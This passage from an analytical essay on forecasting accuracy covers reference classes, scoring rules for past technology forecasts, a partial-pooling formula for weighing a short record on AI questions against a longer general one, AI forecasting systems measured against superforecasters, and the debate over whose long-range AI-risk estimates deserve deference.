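| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | Up to 10; 11 or more | The event happens close to the stated year, with a margin of 30% of the horizon either way | 38–39%; 14% |
| Mullins | 435 | 10 or more | The same margin of 30% | 35% |
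| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20–30 | A tested system exists, or is on sale or in use, by 2020 (with partial credit) | 0.76 on average |

Suppose someone forecast in 1996 that tanks would fire laser-guided shells in 2020. The horizon is 24 years, so Mullins's 30% margin is about seven years, and the shell has to appear between 2013 and 2027. If it appeared in 2005, Mullins would count the forecast as a miss, while Kott and Perconti would count it as a hit. If it appeared in 2025, Mullins would count the forecast as a hit, while Kott and Perconti would count it as a miss.

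Under Kott and Perconti's rule, someone who said in 2022 that an AI would win Olympiad gold by 2040 would be counted as correct, though the medal came 15 years before that. This matters for AI because many forecasters have expected benchmark progress to come later than it did. Kott and Perconti also did not count technologies that the writers of the 1990s failed to foresee, which they call a profound limitation.

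The 30% margin has its own faults. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* cites a 1978 forecast that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would have jobs in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5%, which most people would call a near miss. But Mullins's team treated the forecast as a claim about when the rate would first reach about 55%. That happened in 1985, five years early, so the forecast counted as a failure because the margin on a 12-year forecast is only 3.6 years. The margin also grows with the horizon. A 30-year forecast has a window 18 years wide, which may partly explain why the longest forecasts in the 2018 study did as well as the shorter ones.

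Researchers also have to decide how to treat vague forecasts. Albright's panel rated everything on the list, and the judges disagreed most about ambiguous items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". Kott and Perconti discarded statements like "growing role of information". They also removed qualifiers, which makes cautious writers look bolder than they were. A statement that a technology might exist if research went well became a statement that it would exist.

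Mullins's team wrote a dictionary that gave ambiguous words fixed meanings, and excluded only eight forecasts at this stage. They then managed to check only 435 of the remaining 761, of which 152 (35%) were successes. If all the unchecked forecasts had failed, the success rate would be 20%, and if all had come true it would be 63%. Neither extreme is likely, but the 35% covers only forecasts that someone could check decades later, and these may not be typical of the rest.

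Some forecasters reject this kind of scoring. Kahn and Wiener wrote that their book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, and the US National Academies wrote in 2010 that accuracy is "not necessarily required for a successful forecast". That is reasonable for scenarios meant to provoke thought, but a planner who needs a success rate can't use such scenarios.

### One futurist, several scores

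The measured accuracy of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who argues that technology improves exponentially, can vary widely with the scoring rule. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009 and 2019. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, split the material on 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them from "true" to "false". Dan Luu, who writes about computing, checked a Wikipedia list that one of Kurzweil's admirers had cited for an accuracy rate of 86%.

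| Who scored | What they scored | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 108 predictions for 2009 | 94% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | The 2009 predictions, as 172 statements | 42% |
| A second group of volunteers | The same 172 statements | 30% |
| Kurzweil | 147 predictions since the 1990s | 86% |
| Luu | The Wikipedia list behind the 86% | 7% |

Kurzweil's 94% includes 13 predictions that he called "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. If they aren't counted as correct, the figure is 82%. He also reads his own words generously. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010) describes how he defended a prediction that displays in eyeglasses would project images into people's eyes. He argued that some such systems existed and that he had never said they would be common.

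A forecaster's score also depends on how the text is split into statements. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so a failed prediction about roads earned one point out of two. Splitting can also lower the score, because if several statements depend on one development that never happens, they all fail.

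The ratings by Armstrong's volunteers seem more accurate than Kurzweil's or Luu's, because the volunteers had no stake in the result and more than one person rated the statements. But neither 42% nor 30% measures Kurzweil's skill unless we know roughly how an ordinary person would have done on the same statements. His accuracy seems to have fallen as he predicted further ahead. In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), Armstrong repeated the exercise, and volunteers rated only 24% of the statements about 2019 true or weakly true.

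Difficulty varies just as much among other forecasters. Luu gives the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, but Caplan mostly made very conservative predictions and bet against people who had made rash ones. The *State of AI Report*, a yearly review of the field, ends with predictions for the next 12 months. By 2026 its *Predictions* page listed grades for 69 of them, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate of 48%, not counting partial hits, is close to that of Kahn and Wiener's list, but the report's predictions looked one year ahead and Kahn and Wiener's looked 33, so the similarity does not show that AI is as predictable as technology in general. The misses include a 2023 prediction that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model, which came true after the deadline.

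### Whether AI belongs with other technologies

Someone who puts AI in the wide class of technology forecasts can argue that experts once expected nuclear mining and human hibernation too. Fewer than half of the innovations Kahn and Wiener called "very likely" had arrived by 2000, so on this view confident forecasts about AI deserve a similar discount, much as some of the tournament's teams argued. An opponent can reply that computing is an exception. Albright found that about 80% of the 1967 forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field.

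Both sides make a claim about which class is homogeneous in the sense Beebe's rule requires. Those who apply the discount assume that "new technology" is such a class, so learning that a forecast concerns computing should not change our estimate of its reliability. The evidence mostly goes against this assumption. Kott and Perconti's assessors found 36 of the 38 information statements at least half true, compared with 30 of the 43 physical ones. If the two kinds were equally predictable, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 200 times. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, although technology area was not among their statistically significant factors.

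A planner cannot infer from a higher hit rate in computing whether to adjust a forecast up or down. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, considers someone in 1966 who projected the historic pace of change in materials, transport and medicine, and who would have expected far more than happened, underestimating change only in electronics. Participants in the 2022 tournament likewise expected too much of climate technology and too little of AI. Discounting their benchmark forecasts for hype would have made those forecasts worse.

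Computing is not the only exception. In 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks made dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he has graded them publicly every year since (Brooks 2019, *Predictions Scorecard*). In January 2026 he wrote that he had not foreseen how often SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would fly. Launches had grown by 38% a year for eight years, which is very fast for complex hardware.

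Albright's explanation may therefore be more useful than the label "computing". He thinks the 1967 forecasts about computers succeeded because of steady trends, visible at the time, of falling costs and rising capabilities. A planner can check for such a trend before knowing the outcome. AI benchmarks often have one. Many questions about AI's effects do not, and older evidence suggests they are harder to forecast. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions with what happened and found that people predicted the effects of technology significantly less accurately than changes in the technology itself. AI is therefore too mixed to treat as either an ordinary technology or an exception. Forecasts of benchmark scores probably belong with the computing forecasts, and forecasts of jobs or economic growth with the rest.

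A visible trend is not enough to make a forecast accurate. Kurzweil extrapolated trends constantly, and Luu shows how he went wrong on life expectancy. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, when the gain was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. He concluded that within ten years the gain would exceed a year every year. Luu finds that the more accurate predictors knew their subjects deeply and learned from past errors, though he chose them from memory because he knew they had done well. Wise found no link between accuracy and expertise in the specific subject. Because these findings conflict, the wide class of technology forecasts alone gives the planner little reason to favour AI researchers over superforecasters, or the reverse.

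The wide class is also a poor basis for judging an individual forecaster, because the superforecasters' habit of expecting little change helped them on hydrogen but hurt them on benchmarks. The old studies are more useful for judging kinds of forecast. They give the planner good reason to trust a numerical trend over unaided opinion about timing, and to expect that many of the innovations on a confident list for 2050 will never arrive.

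## Weighing a short relevant record against a long general one

On the four benchmark questions in the 2022 tournament, the domain experts did better than the superforecasters, but over all 38 questions the two groups did equally well. A planner who wants advice about AI therefore has to decide how much weight to give a short record on that subject against a long record on many subjects.

### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

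Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher who took probabilities to be frequencies, gave the best-known advice on choosing a reference class. In *The Theory of Probability* (1949), he recommended using the narrowest class for which one can compile reliable statistics. An insurer who wants to know the chance that a 40-year-old miner with asthma will die this year should use the death rate among 40-year-old miners with asthma if the records include enough of them, and otherwise use a wider class.

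A narrow class closely resembles the case in question, but it has few members, so its success rate may be mostly luck. Luck averages out in a wide class, but many of its members differ from the case in ways that matter.

The rule of using the narrowest class with reliable statistics sometimes gives no answer when two classes overlap. In an example from the nineteenth-century logician John Venn, living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people and benefits nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis. Neither class contains the other, so without statistics on English people with tuberculosis, the rule doesn't determine which one to use. The rule also treats statistics as either reliable or not. If four benchmark questions are enough for reliable statistics, the planner should ignore the other 34. If they are not, the planner should use the average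 over all 38, and the four count for only about a tenth of it.

In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Hájek argues that versions of these difficulties also arise for the rivals of Reichenbach's view that probabilities are frequencies. The classical account treats a probability as a share of equally possible cases, so someone has to decide how to divide up the cases. The propensity account treats it as the tendency of a set-up to produce a result, and people can describe a set-up more or less fully. Subjectivists treat it as a person's degree of confidence, but if they require that confidence to match known frequencies, they have to say which frequencies. Hájek thinks the versions that avoid the problem leave out too much to explain why probability should guide anyone's decisions.

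Hájek also thinks that part of the problem goes away if every probability is conditional. There is then no single true chance that John Smith will do well in Madeira, only a chance given that he is English, a chance given that he has tuberculosis, and so on. Likewise, the domain experts can be better forecasters given benchmark questions and no better given all questions, without contradiction. He accepts that this leaves a practical difficulty, because someone who knows several of these chances still has to decide which one to act on.

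### Partial pooling

Statisticians often use both a narrow class and a wide one instead of choosing between them. In partial pooling, they estimate someone's skill on one question type by taking a weighted average of the person's record on that type and their record on other types. Unlike Beebe's rule and Kampa's repair of it, partial pooling does not require a class that no relevant feature divides.

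Suppose a planner wants to know how far an expert leads a superforecaster on AI questions. The estimate is

A forecaster's lead on future AI questions can be estimated as *w* × (lead on the AI questions) + (1 − *w*) × (lead on the other questions), where *w* = *T*² / (*T*² + *s*²/*n*). Here *n* is the number of AI questions in the record, *s* is the standard deviation of the forecaster's lead from one AI question to the next, and *T* is the standard deviation, across forecasters, of the difference between their true leads on AI questions and on other questions.

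Here *n* is the number of AI questions and *s* is the standard deviation of the lead across questions, so *s*²/*n* measures how much luck affects the average over the AI questions. *T* measures how much relative skill varies between question types. If *T* is zero, the expert's true lead is the same on every subject, the records differ only through luck, and the AI questions get no special weight. If *T* is very large, results on other subjects carry almost no information about AI, and *w* is close to 1.

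The formula gives the weight that minimizes the expected squared error. The average over the AI questions differs from the true lead on AI because of luck, with a variance of *s*²/*n*. The average over other subjects differs from it because the lead can vary between subjects, with a variance of *T*². If the two errors are independent, the error of the combined estimate has a variance of *w*²*s*²/*n* + (1 − *w*)²*T*². This is smallest when *w* × *s*²/*n* equals (1 − *w*) × *T*², and solving for *w* gives the formula.

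In an invented example with the same numbers of questions as the 2022 tournament, an expert leads a superforecaster by an average of 0.15 Brier points on 4 AI questions and trails by an average of 0.02 on 34 others. The spread *s* is 0.30, so *s*²/*n* is 0.09/4, or 0.0225. For simplicity, the planner treats the average over the 34 other questions as exact.

If *T* is 0.05, then *T*² is 0.0025 and *w* is 0.0025/0.025, or 0.1. The estimated lead is 0.1 × 0.15 − 0.9 × 0.02 = −0.003, which is effectively a tie. If *T* is 0.15, then *w* is 0.5 and the estimated lead is 0.5 × 0.15 − 0.5 × 0.02 = +0.065, in the expert's favour. The two terms cancel at a *T* of about 0.055, and above that the estimate favours the expert.

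This calculation treats the four AI questions as independent. If a single burst of progress decided all of them, they are closer to one question, and setting *n* to 1 moves the flip point to about 0.11.

| *T* | Weight on AI record (four separate questions) | Expert's estimated lead | Weight on AI record (four count as one) | Expert's estimated lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −0.020 | 0% | −0.020 |
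| 0.05 | 10% | −0.003 | 3% | −0.015 |
| 0.10 | 31% | +0.032 | 10% | −0.003 |
| 0.15 | 50% | +0.065 | 20% | +0.014 |

The most favourable estimate in the table, +0.065 at a *T* of 0.15 with four separate questions, has a standard error of about 0.11. If the errors are normally distributed, there is still a chance of roughly 27% that the superforecaster is the better forecaster of AI.

Treating the general record as exact also favours the superforecaster. If the spread on the other 34 questions is 0.30 too, their average has a standard error of about 0.05, more than twice the lead of 0.02, so 34 questions are too few to establish that lead. Allowing for this error lowers the first flip from 0.055 to about 0.02, and the second from 0.11 to about 0.10.

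### How well forecasting skill transfers

The choice of type now depends partly on how well forecasters' skill on one subject carries over to another. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, collected 89 correlations between forecasters' accuracy and things that might predict it. Some compare the same people's accuracy on two sets of questions. A correlation of 1 means results on one set predict results on the other perfectly, and 0 means they predict nothing.

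| Sets of questions compared | Forecasters | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random halves of the questions each person answered, about 21 in each half | 515 Good Judgment Project volunteers | 0.75 |
| Two sets of questions from a later tournament | 326 volunteers; 547 paid online workers | 0.36; 0.54 |
| One season and the next | Good Judgment Project forecasters | 0.37 and 0.44 |
| Short-term and long-term questions | Political experts | 0.53 for calibration, 0.44 for discrimination |
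| Questions inside and outside a person's specialty | Political experts | 0.39 for calibration, 0.31 for discrimination |

The last two rows come from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Discrimination measures how well a person gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. The comparison between specialties is closest to the planner's question, and its correlations are about half the 0.75 for random halves. The change of subject may not explain the whole drop. The correlations from one season to the next are almost as low, although each season had over 100 questions of broadly the same kind.

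We can use these figures to estimate *T* roughly. A correlation of 0.75 between random halves means that about three quarters of the variation in people's averages is lasting skill and one quarter is luck. With about 21 questions in each half, lasting skill varies between people by a little over a third as much as luck varies from question to question. In the invented example, luck has a spread of 0.30, so the true gap between two people has a spread of about 0.11. To get *T*, we multiply 0.11 by √(1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is the correlation between people's true skill on one subject and on another.

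Tetlock's correlations are lower than *ρ* because luck adds noise to both records he compared. The usual correction divides each correlation by the measure's reliability, which is its correlation with itself across random halves. Atanasov and Himmelstein estimate this reliability at 0.67 for calibration and 0.74 for discrimination in the Good Judgment Project. Dividing gives a *ρ* of 0.58 for calibration and 0.42 for discrimination, and a *T* of about 0.07 to 0.09.

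That is between the first and second flips in the invented example. The expert is slightly ahead if the four AI questions count separately, and the superforecaster is slightly ahead if they count as one. The real benchmark results seemed to contain about two surprises. If the four questions also count as two, the flip is near 0.08 and the planner should treat the two forecasters as tied.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Tetlock's experts moved from one part of politics to another. Moving from elections to benchmark scores is presumably a bigger step, which would make *T* larger. But superforecasters and experts who join a tournament probably vary less in skill than a crowd of volunteers does, which would make *T* smaller.

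Other evidence suggests that much of forecasting skill is general. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* presents a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in people's accuracy on a wide variety of events. Sensitivity to base rates and skill at revising probabilities based on evidence predicted accuracy even after controlling for general intelligence. The top 20% of test-takers forecast about as accurately as established superforecasters. However, a person's average accuracy across many kinds of event can be very predictable even when their accuracy on one kind is not.

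Subject knowledge seems to help forecasters less than one might expect. In the studies that Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed, people who scored better on political knowledge tests were only slightly more accurate, with correlations of 0.10 to 0.20. Doctors who had worked on a clinical trial were no better than outside observers at predicting whether the treatment would work. The review *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, in which the forecasters had an advantage of about 3%. But the review suggests that expertise may help more in complex fields such as machine learning.

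Some habits that help in general tournaments may hurt forecasts about AI. Good Judgment Project volunteers who revised their forecasts in small steps were considerably more accurate than those who made large jumps (a correlation of 0.45 on separate questions). The project's questions typically lasted about three months. Small steps seem less suitable for a field where a benchmark score can double within a year, although nobody has tested this directly.

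Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that skill at forecasting AI does not transfer well to politics either. The main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote years before "AI 2027". It correctly described chatbots, models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, and the scale of the largest training run in 2024. Its forecasts about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly failed. Nardo thinks the method that worked for capabilities, taking steady exponential trends seriously, often can't be applied to politics and sometimes gives the wrong answer there. This is the pattern one would expect if *T* is large, though it comes from only one scenario.

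### Forecasting systems as a test of transfer

Forecasting systems make transfer easier to study, because one system can answer hundreds of questions on every subject in the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy on general question sets. On questions taken from prediction platforms, Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median.

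FutureEval, a series of tournaments run by Metaculus, covers science, technology, health, geopolitics and AI. In each season, ten professional forecasters compete against a team of the ten best systems. The systems' team scored −20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, where zero means a tie. Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results* put the score at −1.25 in spring 2026, and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, put it at −0.26 for the summer. Neither 2026 gap was statistically significant. Individually, four of the ten professionals still ranked above every system. In August, de Neufville counted systems in five of the top ten places in Metaculus's Summer Cup, a separate contest open to both people and systems.

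Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim that AI systems match superforecasters on ForecastBench. The company, which sells superforecasters' predictions, points out that the human scores come from a 2024 exercise in which superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. The institute that runs ForecastBench acknowledges that its comparison relies on an extrapolation that grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn. The FutureEval results are better evidence because the professional forecasters there compete in the same season as the AI systems.

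Good Judgment also suspects that some systems mostly repeat the market prices that ForecastBench shows them. It cites an earlier finding that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a 0.994 correlation with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026) tested this on the 527 forecasters that the benchmark had scored by August. None beat the price after correction for the number of tests, and 442 did worse. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating it.

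This matters for the planner because "copying a market price" and "reasoning about the news" are different process types, even when they produce the same numbers. A system that copies prices will be accurate only where there is a good market to copy, and long-range questions about AI seldom have one.

The results also change with the question set. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that equalled superforecasters on ForecastBench. On 1,610 harder questions from busy prediction markets, it was slightly less accurate than the market price. But averaging its forecasts with the price was more accurate than the price alone, so the system was not simply copying the price.

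The format of a question matters too. A conditional question concerns what will happen if something else happens first, such as how a change of government would affect the chance of a market crash. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts Alexander consulted expected this gap to close gradually.

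### Whether AI is an anomaly

Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly". He writes that the best human forecasters and forecasting systems have underestimated its progress every year, although their techniques work well in other fields. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and OpenAI's solution to one of them, Navier–Stokes, came in September. If Alexander is right, a forecaster's record on general questions should count for little on questions about AI capabilities, so *T* in the formula should be large.

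Alexander reports that some experts do not think there is a problem. They have a reasonable case. Well-calibrated forecasters should see one in 20 of their 5% events happen. The failures are also fewer than they look, because a single acceleration in AI progress can make dozens of forecasts too low at once. And the errors seem correctable, since Todd says his own forecasts improved after he corrected his early mistakes about trends at the end of 2025.

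The case is weaker when errors repeat. If forecasters were as likely to be too high as too low each year, they would miss in the same direction five years running only about one time in 16. That is suggestive but not conclusive, and the years are not fully independent, since progress may have sped up more than once. Steinhardt's contest is more worrying, because the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low after a year of feedback.

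Neither view fits all questions about AI, because forecasters did well on GDP, employment and the FrontierMath score for 2025. The anomaly, if there is one, seems to concern how fast capabilities grow. A planner asking about employment has less reason to discount a superforecaster's general record than one asking about the next benchmark.

The two sides can state most of their disagreement in terms of the formula. Those who see an anomaly think that *T* is large between AI capabilities and other subjects, while those who don't can hold that *T* is moderate and that the many misses amount to a small *n*. More years of scored forecasts should help settle this, especially if AI progress slows in some of them. A forecaster who always expects rapid progress would look just as skilled as a careful one until progress slows.

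### Choosing the types to pool

Partial pooling weights two records instead of choosing between them, but someone still has to decide which records to combine. Suppose that ten of the 34 other questions in the invented example concern technology, and that the expert trails by 0.10 on those ten and leads by about 0.01 on the other 24. The average over the 34 is still −0.02. If *T* is 0.10 and the planner pools the AI questions with all 34, the expert's estimated lead is +0.032. If the planner pools them only with the technology questions, the lead is 0.31 × 0.15 − 0.69 × 0.10, or −0.023, which puts the superforecaster ahead on the same set of answers.

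Both choices are defensible. Technology is closer to AI than elections are, but the earlier comparison of hydrogen and benchmark forecasts suggests that forecasters can make opposite errors on two technologies. A statistician could pool at several levels, with AI inside technology and technology inside world events, and estimate a separate *T* for each. That would need many more resolved questions than the tournament has, and the levels would still reflect someone's view of which subjects belong together. AI could just as well be grouped with computer chips and rocket launches under "fields with steady exponential trends".

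Statistical criteria for comparing models, such as Akaike's, can help with the choice. They reward a finer classification for fitting the record better and penalise it for its extra categories. They can show that separating AI from other technology is worth the added complexity, but they compare only the classifications that someone has proposed, and they need plenty of data. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. An organisation that issues thousands of forecasts a year could learn which groupings work, but this is harder for a planner who has to choose once between two groups of advisers for the 2030s.

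The generality problem also arises in estimating *T*. The figure of 0.07 to 0.09 is based on how well political experts' skill transferred between specialties, but the planner needs to know how well skill transfers from politics to AI. Using the political figure assumes that the two kinds of transfer belong to the same class. Tournaments that score the same people on AI capabilities, AI's economic effects and ordinary political questions could measure transfer to AI directly, but they would need dozens of resolved questions of each kind.

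## From scored questions to long-range AI futures

Tournaments can measure how well forecasting skill transfers to AI only after their questions resolve, and few of the questions that matter most to the planner have resolved. People who read AI forecasts usually want to know when machines will do most work better than people, how that will change the economy, and whether it could end in catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute expects the next batch of questions from the 2022 tournament to resolve in 2030, and others concern 2050 or 2100.

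### A truth-ratio nobody can count

For long-range AI futures, we know how many beliefs there are but not how many are true, so we can't calculate a truth-ratio. Suppose a participant had answered yes or no to all 172 tournament questions and got 30 of the 38 resolved ones right. Her truth-ratio on those 38 is 79%. On all 172, it could be anywhere from 17%, if the rest of her answers are wrong, to 95%, if they are right.

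Alston would say that she has some definite reliability anyway, but that doesn't give the planner a number.

The questions that resolve first are also a biased sample. A question about whether something will happen by 2050 can close early only if it happens, so every early answer is a yes. Imagine 100 of these questions, of which 30 will end in a yes, ten of them by 2035. One forecaster gives every event an 80% chance and another gives every event 30%. In 2035 the first has a Brier score of 0.04 and the second 0.49. In 2050, once all 100 questions have closed, the first has 0.46 and the second 0.21. Until the deadline, forecasters who give higher probabilities score better. Sempere's example of the yearly catastrophe had the opposite bias, because each year without a catastrophe closed a question with a no.

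Nobody can yet score long-range AI forecasts, so people look at forecasters' records on a related class of questions and assume that those who did well there will do well on the long-range questions too. They disagree about which class to use.

### The dispute over the substitute

Some people who work on AI safety think superforecasters' views on AI risk should count for almost nothing. They argue that a track record is a reason to defer to someone only on the subject where it was earned, since people with excellent judgement in one area often hold odd views in another. Superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, so on this view their relevant record is bad. These critics also think being a superforecaster is a weaker credential than being a mathematician, because mathematicians can check each other's proofs.

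If only a track record on the very subject counts, nobody has earned deference that way on whether AI will kill everyone, including the AI specialists who forecast benchmark results well. Critics make a similar point when they ask which questions the specialists did better on, and whether success on those questions bears on claims about risk. Knowing how quickly models will reach the top score on a test seems to have little to do with whether a powerful AI would turn on its makers. The critics concede that a good record on AI companies' revenue would be more relevant.

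The specialists also decline to defer because they find superforecasters' arguments about AI weak. Critics call this circular, because the specialists are using their own views about AI to judge people who disagree with those views. The specialists reply that anyone deciding whether to trust an argument has to evaluate it somehow. That seems right, but someone who dismisses the superforecasters on these grounds is relying on the specialists' reasoning rather than on anyone's track record. Much of the disagreement concerns a base rate, and choosing one raises the generality problem again because it depends on the reference class. Extinction looks very unlikely if AI resembles earlier technologies, but much less unlikely if AI resembles the arrival of a more intelligent species.

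Defenders of the superforecasters argue that forecasting extinction from AI is partly a geopolitical problem. A hostile AI would have to win a struggle with humanity, so anyone who estimates the chance of extinction has to judge how governments and armies would respond. AI researchers are experts in software, and few of them have studied war or weapons. A planner might therefore believe a researcher about what next year's models will do, but be more doubtful when the same researcher explains how one of them would conquer the planet. Superforecasters earned their title largely by forecasting world politics, so comparing extinction forecasts to geopolitical ones favours them.

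This is a good argument against deferring to AI researchers on the whole question, but a weaker one for deferring to superforecasters. Forecasters can take base rates for wars and coups from a long history, but there is no such history of struggles against machines. Most people who follow the news also have a rough working knowledge of politics, while in 2022 few outsiders had one of AI, so lacking expertise probably reduces a forecaster's accuracy more on AI. Chess masters are better than superforecasters at finding the best move in a chess position. Long-range AI questions fall somewhere between chess and geopolitics in how much they depend on expertise, and it is hard to say where.

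Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018) describes the situation of both groups. Epistemic trespassers are experts in one field who pass judgement in another where they lack expertise. His examples include Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel Prizes who claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Ballantyne defines a field as a set of questions, possibly a very narrow one. An expert has enough evidence to answer those questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. Unlike Goldman, he does not require experts to be mostly right. Isaac Newton was an expert on the physics of his day, although many of his views were mistaken. Ballantyne's definition is easier to apply to AI futures than Goldman's because we can examine someone's evidence and skills before any question resolves.

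Ballantyne calls a question hybridized when answering it takes evidence or skills from two or more fields. His example is what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. Whether AI will cause human extinction is also hybridized, since it involves machine learning, economics, military strategy and probably biology. AI researchers and superforecasters are therefore both trespassing when they answer it confidently.

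Ballantyne thinks trespassers can either learn the other field, as the philosopher Alfred Mele did when neuroscientists claimed to have shown that free will is an illusion, or hold back from a confident answer. Trespassers often defend themselves by saying that critical thinking transfers between fields, which Ballantyne and Dunning, in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, treat as a standard excuse that sometimes fails. Superforecasters can make this defense with more justification than most people because tournaments have measured their general skill, but the evidence on how far that skill extends to AI is mixed. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, accept that trespassers often have relevant skills and evidence, but add that a justified trespasser must also know how, and to whom, to defer.

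Karger and colleagues found that in the 2022 tournament the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views. According to one superforecaster who took part, many of the others suspected that recent AI progress was the same hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions to settle the main disagreements. So the two groups might have kept their views out of stubbornness, or because the format left too little time for each question.

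### Forecasts 25 years ahead

Whichever neighbour the planner picks, the substitution makes sense only if some people can forecast decades ahead better than others. Open Philanthropy looked for evidence in past forecasts of ten years or more and found it hard to learn much from them, partly because few included probabilities or a simple baseline for comparison.

Large collections of short forecasts don't settle whether short-range accuracy carries over to long-range forecasts either. The blogger niplav compared accuracy with time range on Metaculus and on PredictionBook, a site where people record their predictions, and found correlations close to zero. Forecasts made long before a question resolved were generally less accurate than later ones, but long-range questions were, if anything, slightly easier than short-range ones. Perhaps people tend to write long-range questions about things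 that rarely change.

Better evidence comes from questions that Tetlock asked in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years away. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scores the answers, the last of which came due in 2022. In both years forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 states or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. India, Pakistan and North Korea did. In 1997 they also estimated the chances of 40 possible border changes and secessions.

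On nuclear weapons, the specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 and the generalists 0.057. The specialists also did better than a rule that always gave the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Events that the specialists gave more than a 50% chance failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists. On borders, the specialists scored 0.097 and the generalists 0.092, so specialist knowledge gave no advantage. Errors grew with the time horizon about two and a half times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons.

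This bears on the argument that AI risk is partly geopolitical. Which group forecasts better can change between two subjects that most people would call geopolitics, so "geopolitics" may be too broad a class to favour either group. However, the generalists in this study were educated people from other fields who, unlike superforecasters, had not been selected for accuracy.

The study was small, with 34 forecasters in 1997, 11 of whom counted as nuclear specialists. They had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance, and the period was fairly calm. The results show that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but they give less reason to expect this for AI capabilities, which have changed quickly.

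In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The last two questions are still open, as distant AI questions are. The table gives each group's average forecasts. It also gives the 50- and 100-year figures that would follow from the group's 25-year forecast *f* if the risk were constant, which are 1 − (1 − *f*)² and 1 − (1 − *f*)⁴.

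| Nuclear weapon used in combat within | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear specialists | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Other forecasters | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |
| Specialists, assuming constant risk | | | 21% | 37% |
| Others, assuming constant risk | | | 33% | 55% |

The specialists did better on the questions that have closed, because they gave lower probabilities and no war came. But the two groups gave nearly the same answers for 2047 and 2097, so Tetlock and colleagues conclude that knowing which group forecasts better does not help narrow the uncertainty about those dates. If each group had assumed a constant risk, the specialists would have given a clearly lower figure for 2097, and their better record would have been a reason to prefer it. Even then, the planner would have to accept that assumption.

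The specialists' lead also depends on a single outcome. Their Brier score on nuclear war was 0.01, against 0.06 for the others. If there had been a nuclear war between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have done worse, scoring 0.85 against the others' 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues warn that a sudden disaster will worsen the best forecasters' scores whenever they had thought it less likely than everyone else did.

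### Short-range accuracy and long-range views

If skill at short-range questions carried over to distant ones, accurate forecasters might lean towards one view of the distant future, and the planner could adopt it. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for such a pattern in the 2022 tournament. It sorted participants into four groups by accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

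Accurate and inaccurate participants held similar views about 2100, so giving the accurate ones extra weight would hardly change the overall estimate. This similarity doesn't show that people who forecast well over three years forecast badly over eighty, which nobody can test yet.

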